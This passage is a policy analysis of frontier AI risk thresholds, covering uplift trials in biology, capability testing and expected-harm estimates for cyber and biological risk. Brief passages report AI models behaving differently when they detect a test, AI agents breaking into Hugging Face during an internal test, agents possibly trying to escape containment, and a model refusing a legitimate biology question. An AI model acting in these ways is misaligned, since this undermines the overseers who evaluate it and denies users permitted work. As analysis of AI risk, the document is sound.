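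Anthropic continued to treat cyberattacks as dangerous. In April 2026, it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, although its policy did not require this. Its separate compliance framework for California also covers cyberattacks, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

A missing category is therefore poor evidence that a company considers a risk small, but it does show how much discretion the company keeps. When an OpenAI model reaches a cyber threshold, commitments made in advance take effect, and critics can ask whether the company kept them. At Anthropic, managers decided about Mythos Preview case by case. They may have decided well, but later managers under more commercial pressure could decide differently without violating any threshold.

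The difference also matters for how companies choose which risks to cover. One company has two cyber thresholds and the other has none, although both employ experts who study much the same evidence and cyberattacks are the best-documented severe harm from frontier AI. Since differences in the danger itself can hardly explain this, much of the reason must be the companies' differing views on what a policy should commit them to and which abilities they can define clearly. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to name a minimum set of risks, as California and the EU have done, and let companies add others.

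### Measuring dangerous capabilities directly

Gupta and Reddie want regulators to stop using compute as a proxy for danger and test what systems can do. They would count an AI system as a weapon if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or if it is immediately capable of causing harm, whatever its developer intended. They propose "live" benchmarks, which evaluators keep updating, to find such capabilities in small and specialised systems as well as large ones. These tests could catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses and exempt a large one that cannot do much harm.

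The proposal's definition is very broad, since it includes psychological harm and anything that materially facilitates harm. An ordinary language model can write a cruel message, so regulators would need much narrower thresholds. The proposal is most convincing for a few specific abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software, where evaluators can see whether the attack worked.

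Wang and colleagues explain why testing is harder for most other abilities. When a developer builds a system for one task, evaluators know what to measure, can limit the test to the situations in which the system will be used, and can repeat each other's work. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators use sets of sample questions that often bear little resemblance to what people do with the model.

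Outsiders also have trouble verifying a company's results. They would need access to the model without its safeguards, and enough time and computing power to test it properly. Publishing the most sensitive questions would let other researchers check the test, but might spread dangerous information or let developers train their models on the answers. Verification is harder still when a model can detect that it is being tested. Tests also become outdated quickly, because once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the test cannot distinguish a model that has just crossed a threshold from one far beyond it.

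Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses and effects, and strengthen the other barriers between an AI system and the harm. Screening DNA orders is one such barrier, because it can stop a dangerous order regardless of which model helped write it. But this approach depends on someone controlling a later step. A supplier can refuse to make DNA, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers may not need anyone else's cooperation.

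The objections to capability tests are good reasons not to rely on them alone, but they do not make compute a good measure of danger. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers must test their models, while the test results help determine which safeguards the models need. Smaller models with a specific dangerous purpose or unusual training data need a separate rule that requires testing, as the revoked US order recognised for biology.

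California's yearly review will show whether lawmakers are willing to add one. The Department of Technology must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Compute meets all three conditions, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists. The department may therefore find it easier to recommend a different compute threshold than a better test.

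## How much AI adds to biological risk

The biological thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all depend on how much a model would help someone who wants to make a weapon. To measure that help, researchers have to compare what people achieve with and without the model, not just test the model on biology questions. Several teams have now made this comparison. People who used AI did much better on written and programming tasks, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear difference.

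### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much an AI system improves what a person can do, compared with other available means. It differs from marginal risk, which is how much risk the technology adds. A model can provide a lot of uplift but add little risk if the people it helps mean no harm or still lack something essential, such as a laboratory.

The size of the uplift depends on the comparison. Suppose beginners using a new AI model complete a difficult laboratory task 7% of the time (an invented figure).

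| Compared with | Success rate without the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No reference materials at all | 1% | 7 times |
| Internet search | 5% | 1.4 times |
| Last year's AI model | 6% | 1.2 times |

Internet search is the usual baseline because anyone planning an attack already has it. Comparing a new model with an earlier one makes sense for the narrower decision of whether to release it when people can already use the old one. But this comparison can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by 10% over the one before, every developer can report a small uplift, yet users of the fifth model succeed 61% more often than people without any of these models. This is a good reason for California's refusal to let developers excuse a model by pointing to a rival's, and for OpenAI's use of the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

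Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither the company's Beam model nor Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, gives novices material uplift. Before releasing Beam, Reflection gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project, with ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Poor plans from both groups would be mildly reassuring, but nobody worked without AI, so the exercise couldn't show how much either model helped.

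The marginal risk from AI depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as on uplift, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would not be enough to calculate it. Suppose 20 groups attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2. If AI multiplies each group's chance of success by 1.4, the expected number rises to 0.28. If AI also convinces another 20 groups to attempt an attack, it rises to 0.56. In this example, the extra attempts add more risk than the extra skill, and trials with law-abiding volunteers cannot measure how many extra attempts AI would cause.

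### Help for novices and new abilities for experts

AI could add to biological risk in two main ways. General-purpose models, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, could help novices by explaining techniques, planning work and suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological AI models, such as those that design proteins, could let experts do things that nobody could do before. Zakaria (2026) calls these design tools "a different threat surface to LLMs" in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, slides for a January 2026 seminar. Using a new protein design takes basic laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive, which a beginner may lack and an expert doesn't need an LLM to teach.

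Most people fall between these extremes. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that someone with basic university training may gain more from a chatbot than a complete novice would, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed than new skills. AI might help a state weapons programme only slightly, but the programme has the staff and equipment to use that help. An employee of a well-equipped laboratory may be able to get around the laboratory's checks, however good the AI model's safeguards are. Nearly all the human studies so far have tested novices, so they provide little evidence about these other groups.

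LLM agents may also start to operate biological AI tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at the research organisation RAND in which LLM agents could carry out initial interactions with these tools. If agents learn to operate them well, people will need less expertise to use them. Initial interactions are still far from useful designs, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing agents' design abilities next.

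### The first exercises, 2023 and 2024

Concern about chatbots grew after a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023. Within an hour, chatbots had suggested possible pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it did not show whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine.

Later studies included a comparison group that had only the internet. In RAND's 2024 red-team exercise, teams of researchers posed as malicious groups planning a biological attack, some with an LLM and the internet and others with the internet alone. Chan and colleagues report that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. They also describe an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy over the internet alone, and the improvement was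 not statistically significant.

Both studies used models that are now far out of date. They tested knowledge and planning, so they could not show what would happen in a laboratory, where people may fail to carry out a plan that looks viable on paper.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which the organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but nobody taught them the biology or told them which materials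 to use.

The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the virus in the trial cannot reproduce on its own and is generally easier to make than influenza. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

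The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped anyone finish.

The trial is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. Far fewer participants finished than the researchers had planned for (about 19% without AI and 40% with it) or than outside forecasters had expected. This left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

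Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. It meets the standard if the analysis includes only people who attended nearly every session, but a researcher who checks many outcomes should expect one or two to meet it by chance. More convincingly, when Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step but one.

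The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They conclude that an average effect above 2.6 times is unlikely. The 1.4 estimate is probably the best available for novices with mid-2025 models, although it comes from a single trial and the interval includes no benefit.

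The laboratory differed from real life in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to find equipment, obtain materials and combine the tasks into one project, but could also study at home, ask a friend or continue for a second summer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of two funders and had a seat on the advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and registering the main measure in advance left less room for anyone to influence the result.

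### Biology tasks on a computer

Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do at a desk. Its 57 participants were novices who worked on difficult questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten had no science background and alternated between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background, and each usually did a single task under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

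Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates a large improvement in accuracy. Without an LLM, novices were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or about 18%. Novices with LLMs therefore gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, but still got more than four out of five wrong.

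On a test of practical virology problems, novices with LLMs scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. The novices with LLMs also beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

LLMs failed to help on only one set of tasks, in which both groups received the scientific paper that the problem was based on. Participants without an LLM scored slightly higher, 58.2% to 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding the right information. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

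Almost 90% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is worrying for the safeguards of 2025, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would work against a request for a weapon, because the participants were answering test questions.

### Why results differ between screen and bench

The Zhang and Hong studies tested different people on different tasks, so dividing one uplift figure by the other would not show how much laboratory work reduces the benefit of AI. Still, there are several reasons to expect AI to help less at the laboratory bench.

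People learn some laboratory skills, such as handling samples without contaminating them or recognising unhealthy cells, mostly by watching and practising. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they wanted to see the work done. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models could not comment on what those people saw.

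A single mistake also matters more in laboratory work than on a test. A student who answers nine out of ten questions correctly gets 90%, but a researcher who has a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right has only about a 35% chance of completing all ten, unless there is time to go back and fix the errors. A model that gives good advice on most steps can therefore score well on a test even if its user fails to complete the work.

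Novices also struggle to notice bad advice. In the task of joining pieces of DNA, the LLMs often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with LLMs asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. As the weeks passed, participants with LLMs considered them less helpful, while those without LLMs became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

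Medicine provides a parallel. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. Those who used LLMs made no better decisions than those who used ordinary searches or their own judgement, although the models do very well on medical exams. People often didn't know what to tell the model, and the replies mixed good advice with bad. The trial involved no manual work, so a lack of manual skill cannot fully explain the gap between a model's test scores and what its users achieve.

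### What the transcripts add

The novices in the Active Site trial may have failed because they lacked practical skill, in which case better chatbots may not help much. If they failed because the models gave them wrong answers, that barrier should fall as models improve.

Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations with the models to find out. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), they reported that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, for instance recommending the right pieces of DNA where a mid-2025 model had chosen the wrong ones.

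This weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that the difficulty of laboratory work will always protect society from chatbots. But it does not show that novices with a 2026 model would complete the work. Novices who avoid one mistake may get stuck at the next step, and they still have to follow correct advice correctly. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with a 2026 model to measure how much the better advice helps.

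### Trials cannot keep up with the models

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. Participants got access to GPT-5 only when the trial was nearly three-quarters over. By the end of 2026, several newer generations had replaced the models most participants used. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others. Anthropic was describing its own product, but it also had a commercial reason to play down the danger.

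In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who had help from similar models, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. People may learn to use the models better, and agents that do more of a task themselves leave less for the user to get wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

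A new model's good test score does not prove that the laboratory result no longer holds. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the trial began. Participants had access to o3, but hardly any of them finished. Test scores were a poor guide to laboratory results in 2025 and may still be.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes regular randomised trials, ideally one every six months, because a rigorous study takes longer than the time between product releases. According to that account, skilled staff are harder to find than funding. Even the results of a six-monthly trial would cover models that some users had already abandoned, but a series, unlike a single trial, would show whether uplift was rising and how quickly.

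### How researchers rank biological AI models

No comparable trials exist for biological AI models. Researchers have instead tried to rank the models by what they can do and who can get them. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. The two organizations identified 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and found that developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

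The index team then selected 57 state-of-the-art tools for detailed assessment. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues summarise the criteria as maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse. These resemble parts of Tucker's checklist but apply to individual software tools instead of whole technologies. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results.

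| Rating | Tools | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | High concern |
| Amber | 15 | Needs a follow-up assessment of the individual case |
| Neither | 29 | No such concern |

The 13 Red tools make up 23% of the 57 assessed. The share among all biological AI tools is probably lower, because the team chose to assess the most advanced tools, and most of the other 1,050 are probably less capable.

Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools the index classed as potentially dangerous (61.5%) were fully open source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it, which suggests that developers do not routinely restrict the riskiest tools.

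The index doesn't name the 57 tools, so that people with bad intentions can't use it to choose one. But this also prevents other scientists from checking the ratings, which depend on expert judgement, as Tucker's did. RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static, so it is building an observatory that will search for new tools and update their ratings. It will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. Developers will also be able to estimate a model's risk by entering its features into a calculator, though RAND says the result does not certify that the model is safe.

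A Red rating is a judgement about hazard and does not mean that someone could use the tool to make a dangerous organism. Scientists have used Evo, a biological AI model, to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. But Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then confirmed that it worked. Such a pathogen would need several properties at once, including the ability to reproduce in people and spread between them, and an entirely new sequence may have none of these properties.

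### Small models and computer designs

Training compute, which lawmakers use to identify powerful general-purpose models, is an especially poor guide to the risk from biological models. That risk depends much more on what kind of data a model was trained on and what it predicts. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively lightweight model can design new viruses that infect bacteria after further training on detailed genetic data. A much larger model trained to predict how proteins fold might be useless for that purpose.

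A lower compute threshold would therefore cover more harmless models without reliably covering the dangerous ones. The lower threshold in President Biden's revoked order was useful for deciding which developers should report to the government, but it would have been a bad basis for restricting them.

Developers can instead try to control the training data. The makers of Evo 2, a later version of Evo, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect people. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers got around this by training the model further on some of the missing data, although the abilities they restored were modest. Removing data probably makes misuse harder for people who can't retrain a model, but it protects less against experts, who are the main concern with these tools.

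Another option is to limit who can use the riskiest models. The security non-profit NTI has proposed a framework for "managed access", in which developers assess a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users have a legitimate purpose. This could work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for the eight potentially dangerous tools that are already fully open source, because people can keep the copies they have.

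These difficulties help explain why the July 2026 US policy monitors computational design without prohibiting it. Officials would struggle to define dangerous software without also covering tools for designing vaccines, and DNA suppliers that screen their orders have a chance to stop a dangerous design before anyone makes it. But AI may be able to design sequences that work like known dangerous ones while looking different enough to escape screening. The argument for not prohibiting design therefore depends on how well screening works, and screening still does not cover private buyers in the United States.

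### The case for doubt and the reply

Sceptics can make a strong case from this evidence. The only large laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure. The studies that found large effects measured answers to questions, which don't show whether someone could cause disease. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and equipment that Hong and colleagues supplied. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed to produce an effective biological weapon.

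Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher who writes at bede.im asked several models about a method for removing human cells from patients' samples so that doctors can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models all answered, and a molecular biologist rated two of the open-weight answers above Opus 5's. This was only one question, graded by one person, but if other models will answer, a refusal inconveniences honest users and barely slows anyone else. Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this criticism. Hindustan Times reports that the company changed Fable 5's filters in August 2026 to cut mistaken refusals on biology by about 85%.

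Others think the sceptics rely on barriers that are already weakening. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They base this on examples of what models will explain, so their argument depends on how far an explanation gets someone in practice. The Active Site trial, whose results came out later, suggests that such explanations did not get most novices very far in 2025. The trial provides little evidence about the more skilled and persistent people who would be most likely to succeed.

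Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe an AI-controlled robotic system that grew cells about as well as a person could, and an experiment in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following an AI model's instructions. Such equipment is costly, and its owners can check who uses it. Still, forecasts that physical work will remain a barrier need to account for progress in robots as well as chatbots.

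The severity of the possible harm also affects how much evidence is enough to justify precautions. If an attack could kill millions of people, an uplift of 1.4 times would matter even though it is hard to detect in a trial of 153 people. This argument supports precautions with few drawbacks, such as screening DNA orders, more strongly than it supports refusing to answer students' questions. Zhang and colleagues go further and want developers and governments either to show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards before wide release. That comes close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, since no trial can prove that a model gives no help to anyone.

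The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 appeared just before the results of both human studies. Hong and colleagues cite it, among other sources, for the point that too little research had examined whether good test scores lead to better laboratory work. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary, interprets the report as evidence of "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research" since the 2025 edition. Model capabilities had shifted in this way, but the evidence on what people could do with the models had changed much less.

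### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In late 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hindustan Times, the lab will use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and will also work to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The newspaper reports £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and plans to provide access to its models. The lab is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

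Most researchers in this field lack steady funding and access to unreleased models. A permanent laboratory could have both, and could hire the specialised staff that repeated trials require. But if the companies meet their commitments in full, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's money, and they sell the products whose risks it will study. The lab's findings would be easier to trust if it registered trials in advance and published unwelcome results.

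## Comparing biological and AI risks

Governments compare biological and AI risks because they have to divide money and attention between the two, and because they hope that decades of experience with dangerous pathogens will help them write rules for AI. They need a common measure of harm to divide money sensibly, but they can borrow a rule without one if the two technologies are alike in the respects that make the rule work.

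### Real and verbal similarities

| Feature | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Organisms that copy themselves inside people, animals or plants | Files that people copy |
| Physical materials | Samples or DNA, a laboratory and supplies | Advanced chips and much electricity for training, far less for use |
| Who can hold a licence | Laboratories and suppliers | Developers and data centres, but not everyone who downloads a model |
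| How people detect harm | Illness, medical tests and environmental monitoring | Company logs and checks of victims' systems |
| Whether anyone can undo a release | Sometimes, because outbreaks can end | Yes if the model runs on its developer's servers, no if the weights are public |
| Breadth of benefits | Mainly medicine, public health and farming | Almost any work with language, software or data |
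| Speed of change | Slow for the list of known threats, faster for laboratory techniques | New models every few months |
| Whether it can act | It reproduces and evolves but makes no plans | It can plan and use software when someone runs it as an agent |

For regulators, the most important similarity is that both biological agents and AI models are much easier to control before release than after it. Health officials can still end some outbreaks. In 2003, they stopped SARS within months by finding and isolating patients, and vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980. Nobody can eradicate published model weights, because people can make new copies from any that survive. But the weights cause harm only if someone runs them, and by then defenders may have fixed the flaws the model could exploit. An irreversible release therefore doesn't always cause irreversible harm, but the irreversibility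 is still a good reason to review the most dangerous work in both fields before release.

Both technologies can also do harm during research. Most licensing rules apply when a company sells or uses a product, but *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the US select agent programme, points out that dangerous pathogens need earlier control because handling them is itself risky. Thieves can likewise steal a frontier model before its release, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

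Biological weapons and AI differ more in their physical requirements. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once developers release the weights. Biology lies somewhere in between, because an attacker needs a laboratory and supplies, but many legitimate users need them too. The gap between biology and AI may be shrinking. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new groups abilities that once belonged to state programmes.

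Some of the shared vocabulary is misleading. Pathogens and AI models both "spread", but an infected person passes on a virus without meaning to, while people download a model because they want it. Epidemiologists can estimate how many others each patient will infect and how many vaccinations would stop an outbreak, but those calculations don't apply to downloads.

Containment also differs between pathogens and AI. A sealed laboratory has to contain organisms that do not try to escape, whereas an AI agent may try to if escaping would help with its task. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which a pathogen cannot do. AI developers therefore have to monitor what a system does as well as restrict its access.

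Differences in detection affect which reporting rules can work. An infected traveller may spread a disease before feeling ill, and doctors may take weeks to notice an unusual cluster of cases. An AI company can check its own logs and respond the same day, if the person checking them has the authority to act. But nobody keeps such logs for models that people run on their own computers.

Both technologies are dual-use, but that fact is little help in deciding how strict a rule should be. Stopping one class of pathogen experiments may delay vaccines or treatments, which is a serious but fairly limited loss. Stopping general-purpose AI models would affect schools, hospitals and software companies at once. Even if a government thought catastrophe was equally likely from both, it would have reason to prefer a narrower rule for AI.

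### Calculating expected harm

A model's score on a virology or hacking test can't serve as the common measure of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains that such scores are inputs to a risk estimate, which also depends on who would attack, whom they would choose and how. The paper cites the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid by likelihood and impact. The grid can show that one threat is more likely and another would be worse, but it can't determine which deserves more money.

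Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose calculating how much harm AI adds in a year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, and then subtract the harm that would happen without AI:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm per success. Values marked 1 are with AI, and values marked 0 are without it.

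Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. The yearly harm is $2 million. With AI, the criminals make 1,200 attempts and 15% succeed, so the harm rises to $3.6 million. Of the added $1.6 million, $600,000 comes from the 200 extra attempts and $1 million comes from the higher success rate on the original 1,000.

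The same formula works for a rare biological attack. Suppose one group attempts an attack every ten years, with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills a million people. The expected toll is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 million, or 1,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies. If AI doubles the chance of success, it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. To compare these deaths with the $1.6 million from fraud, a government would have to put a monetary value on a life. Transport officials do this when they weigh the cost of safer roads, but Anterola and colleagues prefer to measure biological harm in casualties to avoid another disputed number.

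### A provisional estimate for cyberattacks

Cybercrime happens constantly, so Anterola and colleagues can start from an estimate of its current worldwide cost, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the total among ten types of attack, from stealing passwords to disrupting critical infrastructure, and then assume how many more attacks people would make if a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview were publicly available. They estimate that this would add $67.9 billion in harm a year.

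They call their inputs illustrative, and giving the figure to a decimal place greatly overstates its precision. They chose the number of attacks, success rates and losses so that the ten types of attack would total $500 billion. Leaving out any benefit to defenders raises the estimate. Counting only extra attempts lowers it, because criminals who were already active gain nothing from AI in this calculation. If existing password thieves also raised their success rate from 10% to the 12% assumed for new attempts, that type of attack alone would add another $16 billion.

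The estimate also depends little on how good the model is at hacking. It would still be about $50 billion if the model never completed the main hacking test, because most of the total comes from simpler crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much danger a new hacking ability adds.

For this reason, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on the test rather than the dollar estimate. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. None of the earlier models they list completed it, but in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in a later evaluation. A model would reach the threshold, and need stronger safeguards, once its success rate was distinguishable from zero. Under this proposal, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced the same requirement, even though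 Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

Under the statistical rule Anterola and colleagues chose, a single success is enough to cross the threshold, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. They would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, which prevents a company from stopping early, but someone still has to choose both.

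Success in the simulation may also differ from success against a real company. Anterola and colleagues multiply estimates for each stage of a similar attack and get a success rate of 8.4%, compared with 60% for Mythos Preview in the simulation. They don't resolve this disagreement. The threshold is useful for detecting a new ability in models, but it doesn't measure how often criminals would succeed with them.

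### Why biology has no threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues do not propose a biological threshold that anyone could apply today. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no useful yearly count of attempts. Nobody has observed a complete attack of the feared kind succeed, and the number of deaths per success is hypothetical. Researchers can use later data to correct a mistaken estimate of cybercrime, but a mistaken estimate of biological risk could survive for decades because no attack occurs to test it.

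Better model tests would help, because the existing ones don't cover the whole task. Anterola and colleagues found no test that is still difficult for the latest models, accepted across companies, and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack.

Experts would estimate the chance of success at each stage, and multiplying their estimates would give the overall chance. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out. Its overall chance is 0.5%. Perfect planning advice would raise this to 1%, the most that better planning alone could achieve. Practical help that raised the chance of carrying out the plan to 10% would instead bring the overall chance to 5%.

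Their eventual rule might apply when AI doubles the overall chance of success, provided that the help comes mainly at the practical stages. Planning help alone would not trigger it. That condition makes sense if practical work remains the main barrier, but planning help that doubled the chance of success would raise the risk just as much, and for a pandemic even a small absolute increase could matter. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can also understate the danger if attackers have several routes through a stage, since they need only one to work.

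This argument does not show that biological risk is smaller than cyber risk. Researchers can make a rough estimate for cyberattacks because they are frequent, which also makes them easier to learn from. Biological attacks lack a threshold because researchers have been able to observe so little.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research doesn't fit the formula, because it could increase many kinds of harm without causing any one of them directly. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose watching how fast AI improves. Their threshold is progress five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score.

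The figure comes from the companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress over a year, which amounts to one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also amounts to one extra year, because those three months would produce 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Google DeepMind refers only to a substantial acceleration, which is compatible with either threshold.

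Anterola and colleagues applied the method to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's version of the index rose 16 points in the 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5, or about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate of about 16 points a year. This increase is below Anterola and colleagues' threshold but above the doubling in Anthropic's policy. However, Anthropic means a doubling over a full year, and it also asks whether automation plausibly caused much of the change.

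The method's main weakness is attribution, because a company that bought many more chips could speed up without automating its research. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify precautions whatever the cause, because defenders would have less time to adapt. That is a good reason to pay attention to faster progress, but points on an index can't be converted into deaths or dollars, so this threshold doesn't help a government compare automated research with biological weapons.

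### What experts think

When there are too few events to count, researchers can ask experts. A common method is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a comparable social harm.

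The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked about epidemics in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The participants included biology and biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who had done well on earlier forecasting questions. In 2022, FRI had also run a tournament on threats to humanity.

| Study | Participants | Question | Answer |
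|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, of whom 34 to 163 rated each risk | Chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI cause catastrophic harm within five years | Mean of 21%, or 12% with practical safeguards |
| FRI, 2025 | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people | Expert median of 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test |
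| FRI, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | Chance of human extinction by 2100 | From AI, medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. From engineered pathogens, 1% for biology experts and 0.01% for superforecasters |

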